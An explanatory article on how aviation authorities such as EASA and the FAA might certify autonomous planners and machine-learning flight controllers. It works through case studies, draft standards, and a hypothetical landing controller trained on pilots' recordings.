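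The automation then has to work for the whole flight. Over five hours, it has 100 times as long to fail as a landing system that a crew relies on for three minutes.

An automated system may also have to fly in conditions for which nobody can certify it. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors at high altitude. Alves and colleagues say there is no safe way to fly at that altitude without airspeed data, because the range of safe speeds is narrow. Pilots are supposed to hold the nose angle and engine thrust constant. An automated system could do the same, and might do slightly better by using its ground speed, but its manufacturer couldn't show that this was safe.

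Alves and colleagues therefore propose lower certification requirements for such emergencies. In return, the aircraft should abandon its mission and land as soon as possible, and air traffic control should treat it as it would a pilot who has declared an emergency. They warn that companies could use the exception to avoid certifying difficult but foreseeable cases, and that the system might enter its emergency mode unnecessarily.

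The proposal is reasonable, and the FAA made a similar compromise when it certified Garmin Autoland for emergencies only. It would also suit the extreme-wind landings that Baomar and Bentley studied, if the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to land elsewhere, but it wouldn't justify scheduling a flight into that wind.

### Can an authority approve a planner?

Delegated missions don't have to involve machine learning. On a panel covered by Aerospace America, one expert said that "autonomy isn't dependent on AI", and another said that spacecraft already operate autonomously without AI. The planners and constraint solvers in the Linköping system are ordinary programs, so a reviewer can trace a requirement about battery reserves to the lines of code that calculate them.

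Rockwell Collins and SIFT, in a report on adaptive and intelligent flight software, explain that certification expects engineers to specify and verify a system's correct behaviour completely before it operates. Engineers can check the one route an aircraft will fly under closed delegation, but under open delegation the aircraft chooses its own route, and there can be too many possibilities to check. An area of 16 cells, like the one in the earlier search, can be searched in about 21 trillion different orders. Checking them all at a million per second would take eight months, even without accounting for wind, altitude and other aircraft.

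An authority could approve the planner itself, but engineers would have to prove that every plan it produces satisfies the constraints. Alves and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward because the planner searches a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, and its plans are correct if the model is valid and complete. People can read the model's entries, such as fuel use per minute, unlike a neural network's weights.

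Planning time is less predictable, because a few unlucky choices can make a search very long. The aircraft therefore needs a deadline for planning and a safe default if the planner misses it, such as circling and then returning to base. A modern planner is also a large program full of shortcuts that speed up the search, so verifying all of it to level A would be expensive.

A separate program could also check each plan before the aircraft flies it. Checking an order for 16 cells is much easier than finding a good one. A short program can add up the 15 legs between cells and the flights out and back, compare the total with the battery capacity, and check that no leg crosses a no-fly zone. This checker would need the highest assurance level, but the planner might need less. For a failure that could be catastrophic, ARP4754 allows one of two independent parts to be at level A and the other at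 level C. The planner and the checker must then be independent. If both use the same wrong wind forecast, the checker could pass a plan that runs out of battery.

A company could also limit the set of plans. If the aircraft can choose only from two search directions, three heights and four starting corners, there are 24 patterns, and engineers can test each one in the strongest permitted wind with the heaviest load. This is close to what authorities do now, and Playbook's templates would be a natural way to organise the patterns. But if a crane goes up in the search area, all 24 patterns might be unusable, and the aircraft would have to refuse a search that a less restricted planner could complete.

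Checking each plan looks like the best general solution, because the trusted program stays small however capable the planner becomes. The planner could even be a language model. Fixed patterns make more sense for takeoffs, landings and flights close to people, where small differences in the path matter most.

### Arguing from three properties

The Overarching Properties are an alternative to a fixed list of objectives. A working group developed them with NASA and the FAA. A company has to argue, with evidence, that its product has three properties:

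- **Intent:** the behaviour that the engineers defined is what people actually want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the engineers defined, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

The flaps network shows how these properties differ. If its definition is "extend the flaps at about 1,890 feet", it has correctness but lacks intent, because a safe definition would mention airspeed. A company can choose its own evidence for each property, which helps when no standard exists, but the authority must first agree that the evidence would be enough.

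Luettig and colleagues tried this approach and draft European guidance on ADIMA, a system that recognises which device is connected to an aircraft computer by measuring how the voltage changes with the current. They considered two uses, cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. If ADIMA misidentified another device as a light and sent it the wrong commands, it could start a fire, even though ADIMA doesn't fly anything.

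ADIMA has two small networks. One is a classifier that identifies the colour of a light. The other is an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs each measurement, and a large reconstruction error is a sign that the device is unlike those in the training data. The researchers used 1,600 measurements from 80 lights in four colours.

The classifier scored 100% on its training and validation data. When the researchers connected motors or left the socket empty, it gave a wrong answer every time, usually with a probability of about 100%. The autoencoder caught these cases, but it missed a different type of green light that was accidentally included in the temperature tests. The light's measurements resembled those of a blue light, so the classifier also labelled it blue.

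The project didn't meet 13 of the objectives in the European guidance. Seven don't apply to cabin lighting at level D, and several others concern plans and procedures that were outside the project. One of the harder objectives is to confirm that the data properly represent the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed and approved to work. Luettig and colleagues could collect more data, but had no way to tell how much would be enough. They also found that the guidance focuses on systems that advise pilots, so its objectives on explanations and human factors didn't apply to ADIMA.

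The argument from the three properties had similar gaps. The researchers couldn't show that their list of operating conditions was complete, that they had tested enough, or that they had found every cause of unintended behaviour. For example, nobody had thought to list the green light. ADIMA's inputs are a handful of voltages, and its designers could measure real devices on a bench. A policy that lands an aircraft from camera images would have the same gaps, with far more conditions to list.

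A low-risk network can get further toward certification. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on what evidence would be acceptable for a level D network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the recommendation. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, so engineers can presumably compare the two at as many points as they like, a check that a pilot's recordings don't allow.

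Work at level A is still theoretical. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) used the three properties to build an assurance argument for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centreline after touchdown. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from cameras on the nose and wings, and a conventional autopilot does the steering. Limiting the network to this one job is sensible because engineers can compare its estimates with a survey of the runway. Paul and colleagues call the results promising but say the approach needs further work before it is robust and practical. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new standards and certification processes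 specific to AI.

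## What would the new standards ask of a learned autopilot?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is first writing general standards for aircraft systems that learn from data, while the US FAA works out the evidence for one product at a time, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. Neither has finished, but the drafts are detailed enough to show what a company would have to prove about a learned autopilot.

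### EASA's drafts

EASA set out its approach in a concept paper and published Issue 02 in March 2024. The paper lists objectives for systems that use machine learning and partly applies them to examples, including a visual landing guidance system. EASA offers it as early guidance until formal rules exist, so it isn't binding by itself.

EASA can make the objectives binding on a project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature that the ordinary rules don't cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for neural networks in small aeroplanes, requires a company to meet every applicable objective in the concept paper's first issue. EASA thought this necessary because its rules for small aeroplanes didn't adequately cover ethics or the need to explain a network's results.

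EASA took the first step towards general rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in response to the EU's AI Act. The notice contains general requirements for all of aviation, and a second proposal will connect them to the rules for each area. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations that would change, including those for unmanned aircraft. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

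In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper. The draft extends the paper to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, and to aircraft that may fly with no person involved (EASA, 2026). The public could comment until 12 August.

### Levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share the work with a person. The descriptions below, except for the landing examples, follow a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

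| Level | How the work is shared | Example during a landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information but doesn't deal with the user or affect a decision | It records wind data for later analysis |
| 1, assistance | The system helps a person, who makes every decision | It advises the pilot to break off the approach |
| 2, human-AI teaming | The system acts, and a person oversees it | It steers while the pilot watches, ready to take over |
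| 3, advanced automation | The system acts with little or no human involvement at the time | It lands an unmanned aircraft that nobody is watching |

Like Sheridan's ten-level scale, these levels describe how much authority a system has, not how dangerous it is. A Level 1 system can still cause a crash if a pilot follows its bad advice close to the ground. EASA therefore also considers the harm a failure could do, using assurance levels like those for conventional software.

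### A landing controller as a test case

Suppose a company wants a neural network to land a regional airliner (the numbers in this example are illustrative). The company records 2,000 landings by 40 pilots and trains the network on them using behavioural cloning. From a height of 200 feet to touchdown, the network receives the aircraft's height, speed, attitude, position relative to the runway and estimated wind, and moves the controls. A pilot watches and can take over, which makes it a Level 2 system.

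A wrong command from the controller just above the runway could destroy the aircraft, so its function would need assurance level A. The company can't claim a lower level for the network just because the network is one part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first reject learned components at levels A and B, so the controller would be rejected before anyone looked at its data.

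The company could start by running the network in the background during ordinary landings and comparing its commands with the pilot's. EASA's draft of Issue 03 allows for such "shadow operations", according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). They are a safe way to collect data from real winds and runways because the network's commands never move the aircraft. For the same reason, the trial couldn't show whether small errors build up when the network flies alone. This build-up of errors is the main weakness of behavioural cloning.

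EASA intends to reconsider its limits as methods improve, and the objectives show what evidence it would expect if it did.

### Wind and runway limits

The company first has to describe the conditions in which the controller should work. The operational domain covers these conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers them in finer detail for the learned part.

Here, the operational domain might be paved runways at least 1,800 metres long and 45 metres wide, dry or wet but not icy, with crosswinds of up to 25 knots. The ODD would give the corresponding ranges for the network's inputs, such as an airspeed of 120 to 150 knots and a position within 15 metres of the centreline at 200 feet.

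The ODD partly makes up for the loss of traceability, because engineers can at least show that the network gave a command in conditions they had declared and tested. This is weaker evidence, because a network can give a wrong command well inside its ODD. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of such a system, and aims to keep the uncertainty within known bounds.

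The limits help only if the aircraft can detect when it crosses them. If the crosswind rises to 28 knots at 150 feet, a conventional program can compare that speed with the limit and break off the approach. It is harder to detect a condition nobody thought to list, such as a new hangar that makes the wind swirl over one end of the runway.

### Do the recordings cover the conditions?

Much of EASA's framework concerns learning assurance. This is the planned work that gives enough confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the system performs well enough in new situations. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, which makes a W.

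The data must be complete, accurate and representative of the conditions in the ODD. For the landing controller, this requirement is hardest to meet in strong winds. If 1% of the 2,000 landings had a crosswind above 20 knots, the company has 20 examples. The crosswind can come from the left or the right, the runway can be dry or wet, and there are three ranges of weight and three strengths of turbulence, which makes 36 combinations. At least 16 of them have no example.

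The company can record more landings, have pilots fly the missing combinations in a simulator, or lower the crosswind limit to 20 knots. Lowering the limit is the safest choice, but the new controller would then have little purpose, because some airliners' conventional autopilots can already land in 25 knots of crosswind.

The company needs a separate target for each part of the ODD, because a high overall success rate can include frequent failures in one part. If the controller failed half of the landings in strong crosswinds and succeeded in all the others, its overall success rate would still be 99.5%.

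EASA also wants the test data to be independent of the training data. At ten records a second, neighbouring records of a landing are almost identical. If the company shuffled all its records and set aside a tenth for testing, nearly every test record would have a near-copy in the training data, and the network would look better than it is. It would be safer to set aside whole landings, including every landing by a few pilots and every landing at a few airports.

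### When the right answer is whatever the pilot did

EASA's objectives include checking that the data labels are correct. For a network that finds runways in pictures, an engineer can compare each label with the picture or with a survey of the airport. The landing controller's labels are the pilots' actions, and there is often no independent record of what the pilot should have done.

Some of the actions will be mistakes. Suppose a pilot lets the aircraft drift 6 metres left and then steers it back. The company should cut out the drift but keep the recovery, which is a valuable example, and have a second pilot check where one ends and the other begins. Deleting every untidy landing would improve the quality of the data but remove many of the recoveries.

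Good pilots can also disagree. At 100 feet on a poor approach, half of them might apply full thrust and climb away, while the other half continue at 30% thrust. A network trained to minimise the squared error would learn to output the average, 65% thrust, which is wrong for both plans. The company could have the pilots agree on a rule for breaking off an approach and put that rule in a conventional program, so that the network learns only from approaches that should continue.

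The recordings will contain almost no emergencies. If an engine fails during one landing in a million, 2,000 recorded landings have about a 0.2% chance of including an engine failure. Pilots can demonstrate how to handle one in a simulator, but they may react faster than usual if they expect it.

The company could exclude emergencies from the ODD and have the pilot take over. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute takes about nine seconds to fall the last 100 feet, which leaves the pilot little time to notice the failure, understand it and act. EASA's questions for authorities include whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and it probably isn't in the last few seconds of this landing.

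The company may also need the pilots' permission. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants companies to use pilots' data only with their collective consent and to pay them collectively for its value. The association also opposes using the data to punish pilots. That protection would also help the company, because pilots who fear punishment for an untidy landing have a reason to withhold the recordings that contain recoveries.

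### Testing the trained network

After training the network, the company has to measure its performance on independent data, quantify how well it generalises to new situations, and show that it is robust.

The company should measure a cloned controller's complete landings, including where the aircraft touches down, how hard, and at what angle to the runway. Engineers can check most networks by comparing the output with the right answer in a test set, but the drone policies in *Aero-VPA* showed that this isn't enough for a cloned controller.

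Most of these landings will have to take place in a simulator. By the same calculation as for flight hours, 300,000 simulated landings without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 fail. The company would need 3 billion landings without a failure to show a rate below one in a billion. A thousand computers, each simulating 20-second landings a hundred times faster than real time, could run that many in about a week.

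The computing is therefore manageable, but it is harder to establish whether the simulator is accurate enough. If it makes gusts near the ground too gentle, an autopilot could land successfully 3 billion times in simulation and still be unsafe in real gusts. The result also applies only if the mix of winds and runways in flight is close to the mix in the simulation. The EU's Horizon Europe programme has funded a project called MLEAP to research practical methods for assessing generalisation.

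Robustness means that small disturbances don't cause large changes in the commands. If the measured height changes by one foot, the elevator should move by a fraction of a degree. Engineers can test this by changing every input by its sensor's maximum expected error. If each of ten inputs can be low, correct or high, testing every combination for one moment of a landing takes 59,049 tests. Mathematical methods can sometimes establish a limit on the output for a whole range of inputs at once, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list such methods among those EASA might accept.

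The company also has to explain the controller differently to different people. A pilot at 100 feet needs only a short message, such as "crosswind above limit". Engineers and investigators need to know which inputs led to a command. Where they can't fully understand the network, EASA expects additional safety measures.

### Installing and monitoring it

The company trains the network on powerful computers but has to run it on a smaller one in the aircraft. To save memory, engineers may store the network's numbers less precisely. With 256 possible values for a rudder that moves 25 degrees each way, for example, commands are about 0.2 degrees apart. Rounding the final command this slightly may not matter, but rounding errors inside the network can add up.

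EASA therefore wants evidence that the move hasn't made the network worse. The company would have to repeat many of the test landings on the aircraft's own computer, with its real delays. If the company later changed the computer, it would have to work out which evidence was still valid.

The monitoring continues in service. EASA told Halldale that organisations must define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records. For the landing controller, a useful indicator would be the average distance from the centreline at touchdown. If it rose from 1.5 metres to 2.5 over a winter, the company could investigate before an aircraft left the runway. The company should also monitor the conditions, because frequent strong crosswinds at a new airport would make the controller fly near its limits more often.

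EASA's proposal doesn't allow the controller to learn from these landings while in service. Any learning must happen offline, followed by a controlled and documented update. This is sensible, since a network that kept changing could soon differ from the one that passed the tests. But it also means a fault found in monitoring may remain until the company has retrained and retested the network.

### ED-324, the joint standard

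EASA's objectives leave companies to choose many of the methods. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard to help them choose, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. If both EASA and the FAA accept it, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software, a company could submit the same evidence to both agencies.

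The standard treats a network and the programs that handle its inputs and outputs as one unit, called a "machine learning constituent". In the landing controller, this would include the code that turns radio signals into a distance from the centreline. Grouping them makes sense because even a perfect network would miss the runway if that code confused feet with metres. The standard covers the unit from requirements, data, training and testing through to installation, where DO-178C applies to the software.

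The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. It would therefore not be enough for the landing controller.

The standard is also late. The committee opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example uses should follow by 30 June 2027.

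Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the standard will come too late for EASA's own rulemaking. The FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on the development process and not enough on the finished system. The landing controller illustrates the FAA's concern, because a company could document every recording and training run and still produce a network that has mostly learned to repeat its last command.

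### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* has seven principles, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. The FAA wants to keep existing safety methods unless they are clearly inadequate, and to start by using AI for less critical functions. It would gain early experience from lower-risk aircraft, such as experimental, unmanned and cargo aircraft. It also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which change in service, and will approve only learned systems at first.

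Another principle is not to personify AI. Designers and developers remain accountable for a system's behaviour, so the company that built the landing controller couldn't blame the network for a bad landing.

The FAA has told companies which properties of a trained model it expects them to measure. One is precision, or how closely the model's output matches the output in the data. Others are its expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in the result, its sensitivity to small changes, and whether the data cover the full range of inputs.

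Precision is less informative for a controller trained to copy pilots than for most networks, because the target output is whatever the pilot did. A network that reproduced all the pilots' mistakes would have perfect precision. The company would therefore need to add requirements about the landing itself, such as a maximum descent rate at touchdown.

The FAA and EASA are trying to coordinate. Their leaders plan to regularly review progress on certification and cockpit automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). Bezzecchi and colleagues also want them to run joint trial projects and accept each other's findings, because certifying a system twice could make it too expensive to build.

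### What the first rules leave out

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. These are supervised learning, which uses examples with the right answers attached, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without those answers. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning, so the method behind the landing controller is in scope, although the controller itself is too critical to be covered. DAgger is probably in scope as well, because each round is supervised learning and all rounds take place before the aircraft enters service.

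The first proposal doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which Sever and colleagues used to adapt their policy to a heavier aircraft. The draft of Issue 03 covers it, and EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning.

Highly autonomous aircraft are also out of scope, because they belong to Level 3. An operator who watches one unmanned aircraft and can override it at any time is supervising a Level 2 system. A coordinator who watches many and steps in only after an alert, as the proposed US rule might allow, would be closer to Level 3. Under the draft of Issue 03, a remote person could respond to alerts, or an independent system could monitor the aircraft. That system resembles the monitor in runtime assurance and would have the same difficulty during a landing, when there may be no safe backup.

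Language-model planners fall outside the first proposal for another reason. EASA classes language models as hybrid AI, which the proposal leaves for later, according to Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The draft of Issue 03 would allow them, with strict limits on how critical their task can be. These limits might allow a model that fills in a mission form for a pilot to approve, but probably not one that commands the aircraft.

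A planner that doesn't use machine learning may also count as AI. Waller's slides put search, optimisation and symbolic reasoning in a category called "logic- and knowledge-based" AI, which the first proposal also postpones. The category excludes ordinary programs whose rules are all written by hand, but it might include the Linköping system's planner and constraint solver, which compute their answers from a model of the aircraft. A company could then face new requirements for a planner it had expected to certify as conventional software.

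Under the draft of Issue 03, EASA could also lower a system's required assurance level by one if the system clearly makes flying safer overall. This "net safety benefit" concession would be a significant change, because certification has traditionally given no credit for accidents that a system prevents. But it wouldn't apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it wouldn't help the landing controller.

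### Objections to the proposals

The European Cockpit Association wants people to remain the only decision-makers, and warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It also considers "black-box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. Taken literally, this would rule out the landing controller at Level 2, however well it performed. Pilots have an interest in keeping their authority, but the association's demand that AI meet the same standards as other critical systems is still reasonable.

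About two-thirds of the aviation professionals in an EASA survey rejected at least one proposed use of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. Their concerns included the limits of AI's performance, data protection and liability.

Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that the machine needs both certification and a defined authority under which to operate. EASA's levels describe how much authority a system has, but they don't settle who should be responsible for a Level 3 landing that goes wrong, which is one of the questions EASA suggests authorities ask.

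### Approvals so far

Approvals have come more slowly than EASA hoped. In October 2024, its AI programme manager said the agency's framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved system.

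The clearest progress in the United States is Collins Aerospace's agreement with the FAA about its cruising-altitude network. Collins described the network, its ODD, the data collection and training, and the test results. The agreement covers only how to show compliance and does not approve a product.

A learned system that moves the controls could take much longer to approve. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems or for Level 3 systems that a person can override. For systems that nobody can override, the expected date is 2050. Faster progress in testing could bring these forecast dates forward, but a company that started collecting data on pilots' landings today would have no agreed route to approval at level A.
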